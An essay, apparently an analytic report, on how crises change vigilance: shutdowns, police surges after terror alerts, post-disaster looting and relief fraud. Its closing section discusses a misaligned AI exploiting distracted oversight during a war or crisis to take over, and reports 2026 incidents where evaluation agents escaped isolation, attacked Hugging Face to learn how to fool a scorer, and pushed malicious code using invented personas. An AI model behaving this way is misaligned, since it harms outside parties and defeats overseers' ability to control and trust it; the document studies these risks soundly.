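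Joint exercises let incoming officials practise with the people they are replacing. On 13 January 2009 the Bush and Obama teams rehearsed their response to a series of bombings. A week later both teams had to deal with a report, which turned out to be false, that Somali militants would attack the inauguration. Nobody can say how much the rehearsal helped, but the experiment with Dutch cadets gives some reason to expect a benefit, because teams whose members had learned who knew what coordinated better under threat. That benefit is lost when the participants leave. Obama's and Trump's teams went through a pandemic scenario in January 2017, but Politico reported that about two-thirds of Trump's representatives had left the government by the time COVID-19 arrived.

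The government already keeps watch staff working during shutdowns by excepting them from furlough. The 2019 directive showed that this is not enough, because the people who must act on a warning may have been sent home. Each agency should therefore also keep someone at work who can apply an urgent fix. Excepted staff also go unpaid during a shutdown, and specialists in hunting intruders may leave because they can easily find other jobs.

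Funding that does not lapse solves more of the problem. In 2025 and 2026 the administration used money from an earlier multi-year law to pay about 70,000 law enforcement staff, and in April 2026 it extended this to all DHS employees. Paying salaries did not by itself restore CISA's normal work, so such a fund would also have to cover operating costs and authorise ordinary duties. The fund need not cost much extra, since furloughed staff have received their pay afterwards. The 1,453 people whom CISA planned to send home in February 2026 were away for about seven weeks, so the government paid for roughly 200 person-years of work that it did not get. The objection is constitutional, because Congress controls agencies through annual funding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the multi-year money came without the detailed direction and oversight provisions that usually accompany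 funding.

Short funding extensions avoid a furlough but make it hard to rebuild an agency, because they restrict hiring, training and new projects. The current one expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress misses that date, it will be the third funding lapse of the year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). At the end of November, though, most lawmakers expected another extension, into February or March.

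Before a shutdown deadline, agencies can renew certificates early, install urgent updates and issue pending directives while staff are still at work. Congress could also set different expiry dates for government funding and the information-sharing law. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, the stopgap package extended the law to 11 December, when the funding also ends. Companies could therefore lose their legal cover for reporting threats on the same day that CISA sends most of its staff home.

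## Counting the extra watchfulness a crisis brings

Most crises, unlike a shutdown, put more defenders on duty. Commanders cancel leave, governments release money and grant emergency powers, and people report bags and strangers they would normally ignore. An adversary who attacks during a crisis may therefore face stronger defenses than usual.

In early November 1956, while Soviet troops were fighting in Budapest, neighbouring Romania doubled its factory guards, checked identity cards and watched foreign diplomats more closely. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) judged that the Romanian government had the situation under control. Ordinary people can also help guard against attacks. On 22 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, passengers and crew on a flight from Paris to Miami overpowered Richard Reid as he tried to light a bomb in his shoe.

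Examples of crises that made people more watchful are as easy to cherry-pick as examples of crises that distracted them. Police work offers a better test because economists can count crimes before, during and after an alert.

### Extra police and ordinary crime

Governments put police where crime is high, so a simple comparison makes police appear to increase crime. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) compared 42 police force areas in England and Wales and found that those with 10 percent more officers per head had about 8 percent more crime. After a terrorist attack, however, a government posts police where it fears bombs, for reasons unrelated to car theft. If car theft then falls in those places and not in others, the police are the likely cause.

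Draca and colleagues used this idea to study London after the July 2005 bombings. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) had already applied it to Buenos Aires in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, and Klick and Tabarrok (2005) had applied it to Washington in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*.

| | Buenos Aires, 1994 | Washington, 2002–03 | London, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra police | A guard day and night outside each protected building | Perhaps 50% more on the streets (unconfirmed) | About 34% more hours |
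| Where | 37 city blocks | Mostly the district around the National Mall | Five central boroughs |
| How long | August to December, the months studied | 65 days in four spells | Six weeks |
| Fall in crime there | 75% (car theft) | 15% (all crime) | 11% (all crime) |

In Buenos Aires, a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre on 18 July 1994 and killed 85 people. A week later the government ordered a permanent police guard on more than 270 Jewish and Muslim buildings. The guarded blocks then had 0.081 fewer car thefts a month than predicted from blocks more than two away, which averaged 0.108. Blocks one or two away had no significant fall in theft over the whole period. In August, though, theft also fell one block away, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky suspect that thieves needed time to learn that the guards never left their posts. If so, thieves at first overestimated how far the guards' protection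 reached.

The American government raised its colour-coded terrorism alert to "high" four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Each time, the Washington police lengthened shifts and switched on cameras around the Mall. Crime fell by about seven offences a day, or 6.6 percent, across the city, and did not rise in the other districts. A drop in the number of tourists who could be robbed is a poor explanation, because midday underground travel fell by less than 3 percent and burglary also fell.

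Four alerts make a coincidence less likely than a single alert would. But 31 of the 65 days came in one spell in March and April 2003, which included the invasion of Iraq, so anything else unusual about that spell could distort the result. Comparing the Mall with the other districts removes changes that affected the whole city, and Klick and Tabarrok still find a fall of about 12 percent.

London has the best data because Draca and colleagues had records of the hours police worked. They also tested each week of the year as if the extra policing had taken place then. Street crime fell significantly for six weeks in a row only during the six weeks of the real operation.

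The London figures also help to separate the effect of the police from the effect of a warier public. Tube journeys in the central boroughs recovered only gradually, by the end of the year, but crime returned to normal when the police overtime stopped. If nervous Londoners had been keeping crime down, it should have risen as slowly as travel did. Their wariness may still have made another bombing harder, since people watching for bombers don't necessarily watch for pickpockets.

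Visible police mainly deter crimes committed in front of them. In Washington, thefts of and from cars fell by 43 percent around the Mall, but violent crime did not change. In London, theft, robbery and violence fell when taken together, while burglary and vandalism stayed level. None of the studies measures terrorist attacks, which are too rare to study this way.

### Whether crime moved elsewhere

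Guarding a street doesn't reduce crime across a city if thieves simply move to nearby streets. Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalysed the Buenos Aires data to check for this displacement. They matched 21 guarded blocks with 218 blocks up to three away and 68 further off, all with the same record of thefts before the bombing. Afterwards, theft rose on the nearby blocks by about 0.06 thefts per block per month, while the guarded blocks did no better than the distant ones. On this evidence, the guards may have displaced car theft without reducing it.

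But displacement cannot account for all of that rise of about 13 thefts a month, because all 37 guarded blocks together had only about four a month before the bombing. Thinner patrols nearby could explain the rest. In one neighbourhood, more than a third of some 200 officers had moved to guard duty, although Di Tella and Schargrodsky report that officers from desk jobs and the mounted police filled the gaps. Chance is another possibility, because most of the matched blocks had no recorded thefts beforehand, so their counts could only rise. Donohue and colleagues conclude that the data don't allow firm inferences.

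In *Crime Displacement and Police Interventions*, Draca, Machin and Witt (2010) found no sign that crime in London had moved to neighbouring boroughs or been postponed until the operation ended, though they could not check for movement within a borough. Overtime kept police hours steady in the other 27 boroughs, so protecting one area did not weaken another.

The result may differ when the extra police come from other streets. Donohue and colleagues cite a British government report that street crime in London peaked in the month after 11 September 2001, when police had moved to guard possible terrorist targets. Robberies reportedly rose again when police were redeployed for President Bush's visit in 2003. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an assessor should find out whether an alert added police hours or just moved them.

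### Military and cyber alerts

On the night of 24 October 1973, late in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon. He warned that the Soviet Union might act alone in Egypt if the United States would not send troops with it. Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal. His vice-president had resigned two weeks before, and he had just removed the prosecutor investigating him.

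Washington nevertheless reacted within hours. Nixon was preoccupied, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a few other senior officials had the authority to act. They met without him and put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, a raised state of readiness. Some of them suspected that Moscow thought the president too weak to respond, so the political crisis may have made their reaction stronger.

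Soviet troops did not go to Egypt, but this is weak evidence that the alert deterred them. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the war, later wrote that Soviet leaders had not decided to send troops and that the alert puzzled them. Egypt also dropped its request for a joint American and Soviet force the next day.

The effect of a cyber alert is just as hard to isolate. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CISA launched its Shields Up campaign. It urged every American organisation to fix known flaws, test its backups, require a second proof of identity at login and report odd activity sooner than usual. On 3 March CISA added 95 flaws, many of them years old, to its list of those that attackers were already exploiting. That number reflects CISA's own effort and doesn't measure how many organisations followed its advice.

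The feared wave of destructive Russian attacks on American infrastructure did not come. Shields Up may have helped, but Russia may also have been concentrating on Ukraine or avoiding a clash with the United States. CISA warned everybody at once, so there is no comparison group like London's outer boroughs. It would be useful to measure how quickly organisations fixed the listed flaws before and after February, especially alongside figures from a country that ran no such campaign.

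### The false alarms of November 1956

Alert defenders also react more to meaningless signals. On 5 November 1956, the Soviet Union sent Britain and France notes that hinted at rocket attacks if they did not stop fighting in Egypt. According to a well-known story, American commanders received four reports that night that together looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The explanations in the table come from The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age*.

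| Report | Usual explanation | Evidence from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey | A flock of swans | The CIA's released bulletin of 7 November does not mention them |
| 100 Soviet MiG fighters over Syria | An escort for Syria's president, with the number exaggerated | The CIA reported that 20 MiGs had apparently moved from Egypt to Syria before 1 November |
| A British bomber shot down in Syria | An emergency landing after mechanical trouble | Fighters did shoot down a British aircraft |
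| A Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea | A routine exercise | The released bulletin does not mention it |

At least one of the harmless explanations is wrong. *Canberra Down!* (Nicolle, 2003) describes how fighters intercepted a British Canberra reconnaissance aircraft over Syria on the last day of the war. Damascus radio announced the success on 6 November. The report was therefore true, although it did not mean that a Soviet attack had begun.

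The story is poorly sourced overall. Most versions are short retellings, often based on Paul Bracken's 1983 book on the command of nuclear forces. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *a series of misinterpretations* says NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, almost triggered nuclear strikes, but NORAD did not exist until 1957. The released CIA bulletin does not mention the swans or the fleet, but this proves little because censors removed parts of it before its release.

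American intelligence analysts did not conclude that a general war was starting. In an estimate of 6 November, which the CIA attached to the bulletin, they judged that Moscow would almost certainly not attack Britain or France themselves but might make small attacks on those countries' forces in the Mediterranean. The reports of military movements were probably not independent of one another, because the war in Egypt had several countries' forces moving at once.

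Some of the signals that month were real. Maloney writes in *1956 B-47 Crash in Canada During Hungarian-Suez Crisis* that Khrushchev sent more than 20 bombers into the Arctic and that the United States answered with 72 of its own, one of which crashed in Canada. Each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

Later alerts caused accidents too. During the 1973 alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at an air base in Michigan set off the alarm for the whole base, and bomber crews started their engines before the duty officer called them back. In London on 22 July 2005, the day after a second group of bombers failed in their attack, police mistook a Brazilian electrician, Jean Charles de Menezes, for one of the fugitives and shot him dead.

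### Why alertness fades

Attention can decline within a single shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer jump around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Volunteers who rested every other half-hour showed no such decline.

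Researchers still disagree about the cause. Watchers may tire mentally, in which case rest should help. Or they may learn that signals are rare and start to demand stronger evidence before responding, in which case occasional test signals should help. Mackworth's experiment doesn't show what happens to an army or a company over two months, when money also runs out, neglected work piles up, and leaders begin to doubt that an attack is coming.

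In July 2022, five months into the war in Ukraine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on maintaining a strengthened security posture over a long period. It advises organisations to spread the workload so that front-line staff can take breaks, to let those staff make more everyday decisions, and to review temporary measures adopted in a hurry. It also recommends getting basic protections right, since repaired flaws stay repaired even when staff are tired. The advice is sensible, but it is not based on a trial comparing organisations that followed it with others that did not.

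Extra protection can weaken between attacks, as it did in Buenos Aires. After a bomb destroyed the Israeli embassy in March 1992, police paid more attention to prominent Jewish centres, including the one bombed in 1994. According to Di Tella and Schargrodsky, this extra attention "declined gradually" over the following months. Some protection remained in 1994, but it did not stop the van carrying the bomb. Donohue and colleagues cite a news report that a police car stood permanently outside the centre and that the explosion killed two officers.

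The fixed posts that followed the 1994 bombing were still there nearly ten years later. A post can outlast the fear that prompted it because it stays until somebody decides to remove it, although the officer may no longer be very attentive. Guarding a block cost about $3,400 a month in police wages and prevented roughly $680 worth of car theft, so the government must have believed the posts were also preventing something worse.

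### Estimating the effect for a particular adversary

A crisis tends to raise alertness toward the attack that defenders expect and may lower it elsewhere. A terrorism alert puts officers outside stations and synagogues, where they can deter car thieves as well as bombers. Those officers don't hinder fraudsters, who may benefit if investigators have moved to counterterrorism, as FBI agents did after 2001.

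For each adversary, an assessor can ask:

- Does this adversary have to get past the people, cameras or checks that the alert has added?
- Did the extra hours come from overtime and new staff, or from the team that normally watches this adversary?
- How long has the alert lasted, and who is paying for it?

The London study can be used to turn the answers into rough numbers for street crime. Draca and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more police activity reduces crime by about 3 percent. Suppose a city adds 40 percent to police hours in its centre by taking 20 percent from its suburbs. Crime should fall by about 12 percent in the centre and, if the rule also works in reverse, rise by about 6 percent in the suburbs. A gang that normally commits half its thefts in each place would commit about 3 percent fewer overall. A gang that normally commits less than a third of its thefts in the centre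 would commit more overall during the alert.

The gang could also move all its work to the suburbs, and the city would then have made things easier for it. How far an adversary can move therefore matters as much as where it usually operates. A car thief can walk to another street, while a group that has spent a year preparing to attack one embassy may have no second target.

There is no comparable figure for spies, hackers or foreign armies, so an assessor has to measure vigilance directly. The test reports already suggested for depleted units would work here too, if the assessor sends them to both the reinforced team and a team that has lent it staff, in the first week of the alert and again in the sixth. If the reinforced team is slower in the sixth week, the assessor should not use its first-week result to estimate its vigilance for the rest of the crisis.

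A patient adversary can also wait for an alert to end. London's thieves apparently did not, but states can usually wait longer, so the same alert may only postpone a state's attack.

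## Predicting how people behave after a disaster

An earthquake or flood can keep the police out of much of a city for days. Until they return, protection depends largely on the residents. Since the 1950s, sociologists studying disasters have mostly found people helping one another, though officials often expect them to panic and loot.

### What disaster sociologists found

Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* traces research on how people behave in disasters to the Cold War, when the American government worried about how the public would behave in a nuclear attack. Researchers could not study one, so teams from the University of Chicago, including the sociologist Charles Fritz, interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. Enrico Quarantelli, who had worked on these studies, later founded the Disaster Research Center with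 Russell Dynes and another colleague. The center sent interviewers to disaster sites during the emergency or soon afterwards.

*Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008) reviews half a century of this work. It covers common beliefs for which the early field studies had found little or no support: that people flee in panic, loot, wait passively for help and desert their jobs. Survivors usually start searching for victims before any rescue team arrives. By one widely cited estimate, relatives and neighbours freed about 27,000 of the 35,000 people trapped by the Kobe earthquake of 1995.

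The finding that panic is rare depends partly on how researchers define panic. Sociologists generally use the word for flight in which people lose self-control and disregard others. Someone who runs from a fire in terror but stops to help a stranger has not panicked by this definition, though the distinction may not matter to an official worried about a blocked exit.

Looting is also much rarer than talk of it. Quarantelli (1994) reports in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* that surveys typically find 70 to 90 percent of people in a stricken area have heard looting stories, though often no looting seems to have occurred. The few looters tend to be outsiders who act alone and in secret, and occasionally members of the security forces sent to prevent looting. In a riot, by contrast, local people loot openly, in groups and with their neighbours' approval.

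Interviews are limited evidence about crime, since few people volunteer that they stole something. Quarantelli also restricts the conclusion to highly urbanised and industrialised countries and to the emergency itself. Even there he allows for exceptions, such as the mass looting on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo in 1989.

### When officials fear the public

If officials wrongly expect disorder, their precautions may do more harm than the public would have done. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) distinguishes three forms of what writers often call "elite panic": people in power may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves.

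New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is the usual example. The police chief claimed on Oprah Winfrey's show that babies were being raped, although there were very few official reports of rape or murder, according to Jasper (2012). On 31 August, two days after the storm, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looters, while people were still trapped in flooded houses. On 4 September, officers responded to a report of shots fired at their colleagues and shot six unarmed people at the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

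The killings are well documented, because five former officers eventually pleaded guilty. The effect of diverting 1,500 officers from rescue is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how many more people they would have reached. Some looting did happen in New Orleans, so the order was not simply a reaction to rumour. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". A proper test would also have to count the times when officials feared disorder and were right, and the times when they were too relaxed.

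Officials may have been too relaxed in Concepción, Chile's second-largest city, where crowds looted supermarkets and large shops after the earthquake of 27 February 2010. Grandón, Acuña and colleagues (2014), in *Saqueos y autodefensa* ("Looting and self-defence"), interviewed five people who had joined the looting and five who had guarded their neighbourhoods. Both groups complained that the government had been slow to send troops. According to Global Voices (2010), the most common opinion among local people posting online was that the troops were needed.

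The residents had their own version of elite panic. Local radio warned that hordes were coming to attack homes, so people armed themselves and blocked their streets, but no crowd attacked any homes. One man recalled waiting on a corner for people from a nearby district to attack. The next settlement was expecting an attack from his, and the district he feared was expecting one from the hill. Fear of disorder is evidently not confined to elites, though a government that acts on it can do more damage than residents can.

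### What crime data add

Chile also provides some of the best measurements of crime after a disaster. *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime* (García Hombrados, 2019) used a yearly survey that asked more than 25,000 urban households whether they had been victims of crime. It mainly compared 16 municipalities near the earthquake with 19 far away, before and after 2010.

Before the earthquake, 7.1 percent of households near the epicentre had a burglary each year, compared with 4.7 percent in the distant municipalities. Afterwards the rate near the epicentre fell by about 2 percentage points relative to the distant areas. Drawing the boundaries differently gives smaller falls, so the estimated reduction ranges from 15 to 30 percent. The reduction lasted for all four years studied. The gap between the two groups had been stable from 2007 to 2009, which suggests that it was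 not already closing before the earthquake.

The household survey's results are compatible with the looting that broke out in 33 municipalities, because the survey did not cover supermarkets. Police records for March 2010 are also consistent with this. Compared with distant municipalities, home burglary was lower by about 0.1 per 1,000 people (the January average was 0.33), while burglary of other premises showed no significant change. Police may also record the looting of a shop by hundreds of people as a single offence.

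Studies of other disasters differ on which crimes rise. The table combines García Hombrados's review of earlier work with *Natural disasters, violence and crime* (2018), on Chilean wildfires, and two studies of Mexico, *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime?* and *Organized crime after earthquakes*.

| Disaster | Rose | Fell or did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Northridge earthquake, California, 1994 | | Residents' risk of property or violent crime |
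| Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans, 2005 | Burglary | Most other property crime, for some months |
| Hurricane Rita, Houston, 2005 | Burglary, vehicle theft | |
| Chilean earthquake, 2010 | Looting of shops | Home burglary, vehicle theft |
| Chilean wildfires, 2017 | Domestic violence | Property crime, other violent crime |
| Mexican earthquakes, 2017 | Assault (14%), vandalism (8%), kidnapping (4%) | |

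The evidence that crime increases after a disaster is strongest for domestic and sexual violence. Neighbours watching the street can do little about violence inside a home, and a family living in a damaged house or a shelter may be under more strain.

Burglary seems to depend on whether residents stay. In Houston, burglary and vehicle theft rose just before and after Hurricane Rita, when officials ordered residents to evacuate, but not around Katrina a month earlier, when there was no such order. Neither storm did much damage in the city, so empty homes explain the rise better than destruction does, though two storms are a small sample.

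### Why the records mislead

Police records can understate crime after a disaster. Victims may be unable to reach a police station, and officers may be too busy to write reports. Someone who returns to an emptied house after a month may not know when the burglary happened. In Chile, about half of burglaries go unreported even in normal times. García Hombrados found no systematic change in the share that victims reported after the earthquake, but this check covered whole regions and years, not the first chaotic days.

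Crime rates can also rise because the population has fallen. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has ten burglaries a month, and 8,000 people leave. If there are still ten burglaries the next month, the rate per 1,000 residents rises from 1 to 5. Burglaries per home would be a better measure.

The number of arrests depends on how many officers are looking for offenders. Police arrested dozens of people in the evacuation zones of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, some for burglary and others only for breaking the curfew. With so many officers in the area, arrests could have risen even if burglary had fallen. A careful study of those fires would compare the rate of burglaries per standing home in evacuated districts with the rate in similar districts where people stayed.

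### Where looting becomes likely

Grandón and colleagues cite earlier research in which looting was more likely where devastation was widespread, the government failed to give clear information about aid, and society was already very unequal. *Entendiendo el Comportamiento Cívico Post-Terremoto* (2012) ("Understanding civic behaviour after the earthquake") found a pattern within Chile that only partly fits this, with poverty and minor housing damage among the factors that best explained where looting occurred. Perhaps people whose homes had collapsed were too busy with rescue and shelter to loot.

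Trust among neighbours also affects how people behave after a disaster. Dussaillant and Guzmán, in *Trust via disasters*, find that the earthquake could build trust, but less so where weak social ties had led to looting and violence. García Hombrados thinks stronger ties explain the lasting fall in burglary, because residents near the epicentre set up more community alarms and exchanged more telephone numbers. Burglary fell more than twice as much in municipalities that increased such measures as in those that did not, although the difference could be due to chance.

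The same person can both help and prey on others after a disaster. In Concepción, people who had looted shops also guarded their own streets. Some described the looting as a way to get food and nappies, others as compensation for years of abuse by the big stores, and they tended to say that other people were the greedy ones. A forecast should therefore specify the target as well as the place. In the first days in Concepción, when police control had broken down, large shops were at risk, but occupied homes with neighbours on watch were fairly safe.

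### Fraud after Katrina

Fraud usually comes after looting, once governments begin to pay for the recovery. It provides the clearest evidence of opportunism because auditors can trace payments.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) normally inspected damage before it paid for a loss. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, it sent households $2,000 each without first requiring proof. GAO's *Expedited Assistance for Victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2006) reports that people who applied on FEMA's website had to pass an identity check, but the 60 percent who registered by telephone did not. FEMA officials said that they had asked for a telephone check before the storms, but that budget constraints and other factors had delayed it.

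Congress's auditors applied to FEMA online and by phone using false names and addresses. FEMA rejected every online application and advised the applicants to telephone. When they gave the same false details by phone, FEMA accepted them and sent cheques. The test measured a window of reduced vigilance unusually directly, because only the check differed between the two routes.

In *Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief*, Kutz and Ryan (2006) estimated that about 16 percent of payments, worth $1 billion, were improper and potentially fraudulent, with a margin of error from $600 million to $1.4 billion. They checked the identities and addresses behind a random sample of 250 payments. One applicant had given an address inside a cemetery. The estimate includes some honest mistakes but excludes payments for invented damage and for losses that insurers had already covered. The Department of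 Homeland Security disputed the estimate, according to GAO.

Government Executive's *Panel blasts FEMA over new, higher fraud estimate* (2006) gives FEMA's usual rate of waste and fraud as 1 to 3 percent. The rise to 16 percent is probably real, but part of it may come from how fraud was measured, since auditors who visit addresses will find more false claims than an agency that doesn't.

### Fraud during the pandemic

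The sums were a hundred times larger during COVID-19. Congress expanded unemployment insurance and created two big loan programmes for businesses, both run by the Small Business Administration (SBA). The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) made forgivable loans through banks and other lenders, while the SBA lent directly through the Economic Injury Disaster Loan (EIDL) programme.

| Programme | Estimated fraud or improper payments | Share of money paid |
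|---|---|---|
| Aid to households after Katrina and Rita | $1 billion | 16% |
| Pandemic unemployment insurance | $100–135 billion | 11–15% |
| EIDL | $136 billion | About a third |
| PPP | $64 billion | 8% |

The unemployment estimate comes from GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). The Labor Department thought it was probably too high, and its inspector general had given a figure of $76 billion, according to Lardner and McDermott. The loan estimates come from the SBA's inspector general, as reported in The Fiscal Times' *Watchdog Finds More Than $200 Billion in Potential Fraud*.

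The SBA put fraud in its pandemic programmes at only $36 billion, according to Accounting Today's *Fraudulent COVID aid from the SBA*. The inspector general counted potential fraud, whereas the SBA counted only cases it still considered likely fraud after a review. The agency also argued that fraudsters don't repay loans. If so, at most 26 percent of EIDL borrowers could be fraudsters, since The Washington Times (2023) reports that 74 percent had made payments. The inspector general's figure was 34 percent. But a fraudster might make some payments to avoid attention, and the share of borrowers who are fraudsters can differ from the share of money they received. The true figure could be well above $36 billion and well below the inspector general's $200 billion.

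Both sides agree that speed was a cause of the fraud. In a response quoted by Good Morning America, the SBA acknowledged that officials had put speed first and weakened controls for several months. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) dates 86 percent of the fraud to the first nine months.

The 86 percent has to be compared with the share of all the money that was lent early, which was also large. PPP had lent about two-thirds of its total by August 2020. If the same was true of all the programmes together, a dollar lent early was about three times as likely to go to a fraudster as one lent later. The SBA published the figure under a new administration, which had a political interest in blaming the old one, but a difference of that size would be consistent with weaker early checks.

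### The price of a check

Paying without checks can still be the right choice. Suppose 90,000 honest households and 10,000 fraudsters each apply for $2,000 (all the numbers are invented). Paying everyone at once would lose $20 million to fraud. A two-week check would stop 80 percent of the fraudsters and save $16 million, but it would also refuse 3 percent of the honest households, who would lose $5.4 million in aid. The net gain is $10.6 million, or about $118 per honest household. If waiting two weeks would harm the average household by more than that, for instance because it has nowhere to sleep, the government should pay at once.

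An instant identity check that stopped half of the fraudsters and wrongly refused 1 percent of honest applicants would gain $8.2 million without delaying anyone. The two-week check would be better only if the wait cost each household less than about $27. FEMA's website already had an instant check, so the need for speed does not explain why telephone applicants could avoid one.

News of easy money also attracts more fraudsters. If it triples their number to 30,000, the two-week check becomes worthwhile as long as the delay costs no more than about $473 per household. A government that relaxes checks should therefore monitor the number of suspicious applications and be ready to restore the checks.

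Paying first and recovering the money later has worked badly. By November 2006 FEMA had collected about $7 million of the estimated $1 billion, according to GAO. States recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, roughly 1 percent of the estimated fraud. In March 2025, GAO's *Covid-19 relief* (2025) still called for better controls over how the SBA refers likely fraud for investigation.

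### Watchful residents and unchecked claims

After a disaster, residents may notice more while institutions verify less. Neighbours can spot a stranger carrying a television, but not one person filing 15 claims under 15 Social Security numbers, as happened after Katrina. An assessor who averaged the two kinds of vigilance would overestimate the risk of burglary and underestimate the risk of fraud.

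Residents can also fail to notice someone who seems to be helping. During the Los Angeles fires, police arrested a suspected burglar dressed as a firefighter. A spy who wanted to enter a damaged office could similarly pose as a repair worker, especially if the guards had stopped checking passes to speed up the work. (This is an inference from how fraud works, not a documented pattern.)

Before a disaster, agencies can decide which checks to suspend and for how long, and which instant checks to keep for every claim, whether it is made online, by telephone or in person. During the first week, they can repeat the auditors' test by submitting a few false claims through each route. If one route accepts a claim that another rejects, they can fix the weakness before paying out most of the money.

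## Judging whether a misaligned AI could count on distracted oversight

The adversaries in the earlier cases were all people, but some AI researchers also worry about a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Its main obstacle would be oversight, which consists of the people, rules and automated checks used to monitor and stop an AI system. If a war or a pandemic kept those people busy, the system might succeed at something that would normally fail.

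### Where the idea comes from

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world in which AI systems run factories, write most code and mostly monitor one another. If one system misbehaves, the others oppose it or alert humans. The danger is that many systems could turn against humans at once. As in a coup, each has reason to join only if it expects the rest to join, so either almost none join or almost all do.

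Christiano then lists what might shift the systems from one state to the other, starting with an outside shock. He says a "hot war" would make it harder for humans to detect problems and intervene, and would give "more cover for something weird to happen."

The remark takes about 17 seconds of a half-hour talk, and Christiano offers no evidence for it. Christiano's earlier essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) also predicts in passing that an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states or a natural disaster. Nobody seems to have developed the idea at length.

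A war could help the AI systems in Christiano's story by distracting their overseers. It could also serve as a signal for the systems to act together, because systems that can't safely contact one another could all read about the same war. Christiano doesn't state this second possibility explicitly, but it follows from the comparison with a coup, and the signal would work even if the overseers were as attentive as ever.

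Other writers on AI risk give crises a small role. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. Such a system would hardly need a distraction, and a very weak system would fail even if the whole security team were absent. A crisis would therefore matter most for a system in between, whose success is otherwise in doubt. Christiano doesn't treat a crisis as essential either. He puts the chance of the outcomes described in his talk at "tens of percent" and says that one could remove almost any single factor and still be left with some risk.

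### Two incidents in July 2026

No AI is known to have attempted a takeover. But in July 2026 AI agents twice attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack, and the records show when people noticed. (An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

The larger incident began at OpenAI during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents that were stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had left one another messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined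 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

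| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after an outage late on the 4th | Agents had administrator control of an internal software store | Staff took the store offline that day; cyber evaluations resumed on Tuesday |
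| About Saturday 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection | An intruder in its systems | Staff ended the attack two days later |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| Tuesday 28 July, morning | AISI's general security monitoring | Data leaving a test system | Staff stopped every run within an hour |

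The date on which Hugging Face detected the attack is approximate. It comes from the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it.

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. On Monday 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and that OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

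### Whether the agents chose their moment

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a weekend attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the actions Hugging Face reconstructed from Thursday 9 to Monday 13 July. Of about 17,600 actions, 66 percent fell on the Saturday and Sunday.

The events in METR's account explain the date without assuming that the agents waited for the weekend. OpenAI staff launched the first runs on Tuesday 7 July and more on Friday and Saturday. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on Friday morning, and others spent the rest of that day trying to access private datasets. Early on Saturday, the same agent found a technical weakness. Agents began using it within minutes, according to OpenAI's log, and hundreds of others soon joined in. An attacker waiting for the weekend would have held back on Friday,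 but these agents seem to have tried whatever they could as soon as they could. Activity fell on Sunday because many runs had ended, though METR could not establish why they ended.

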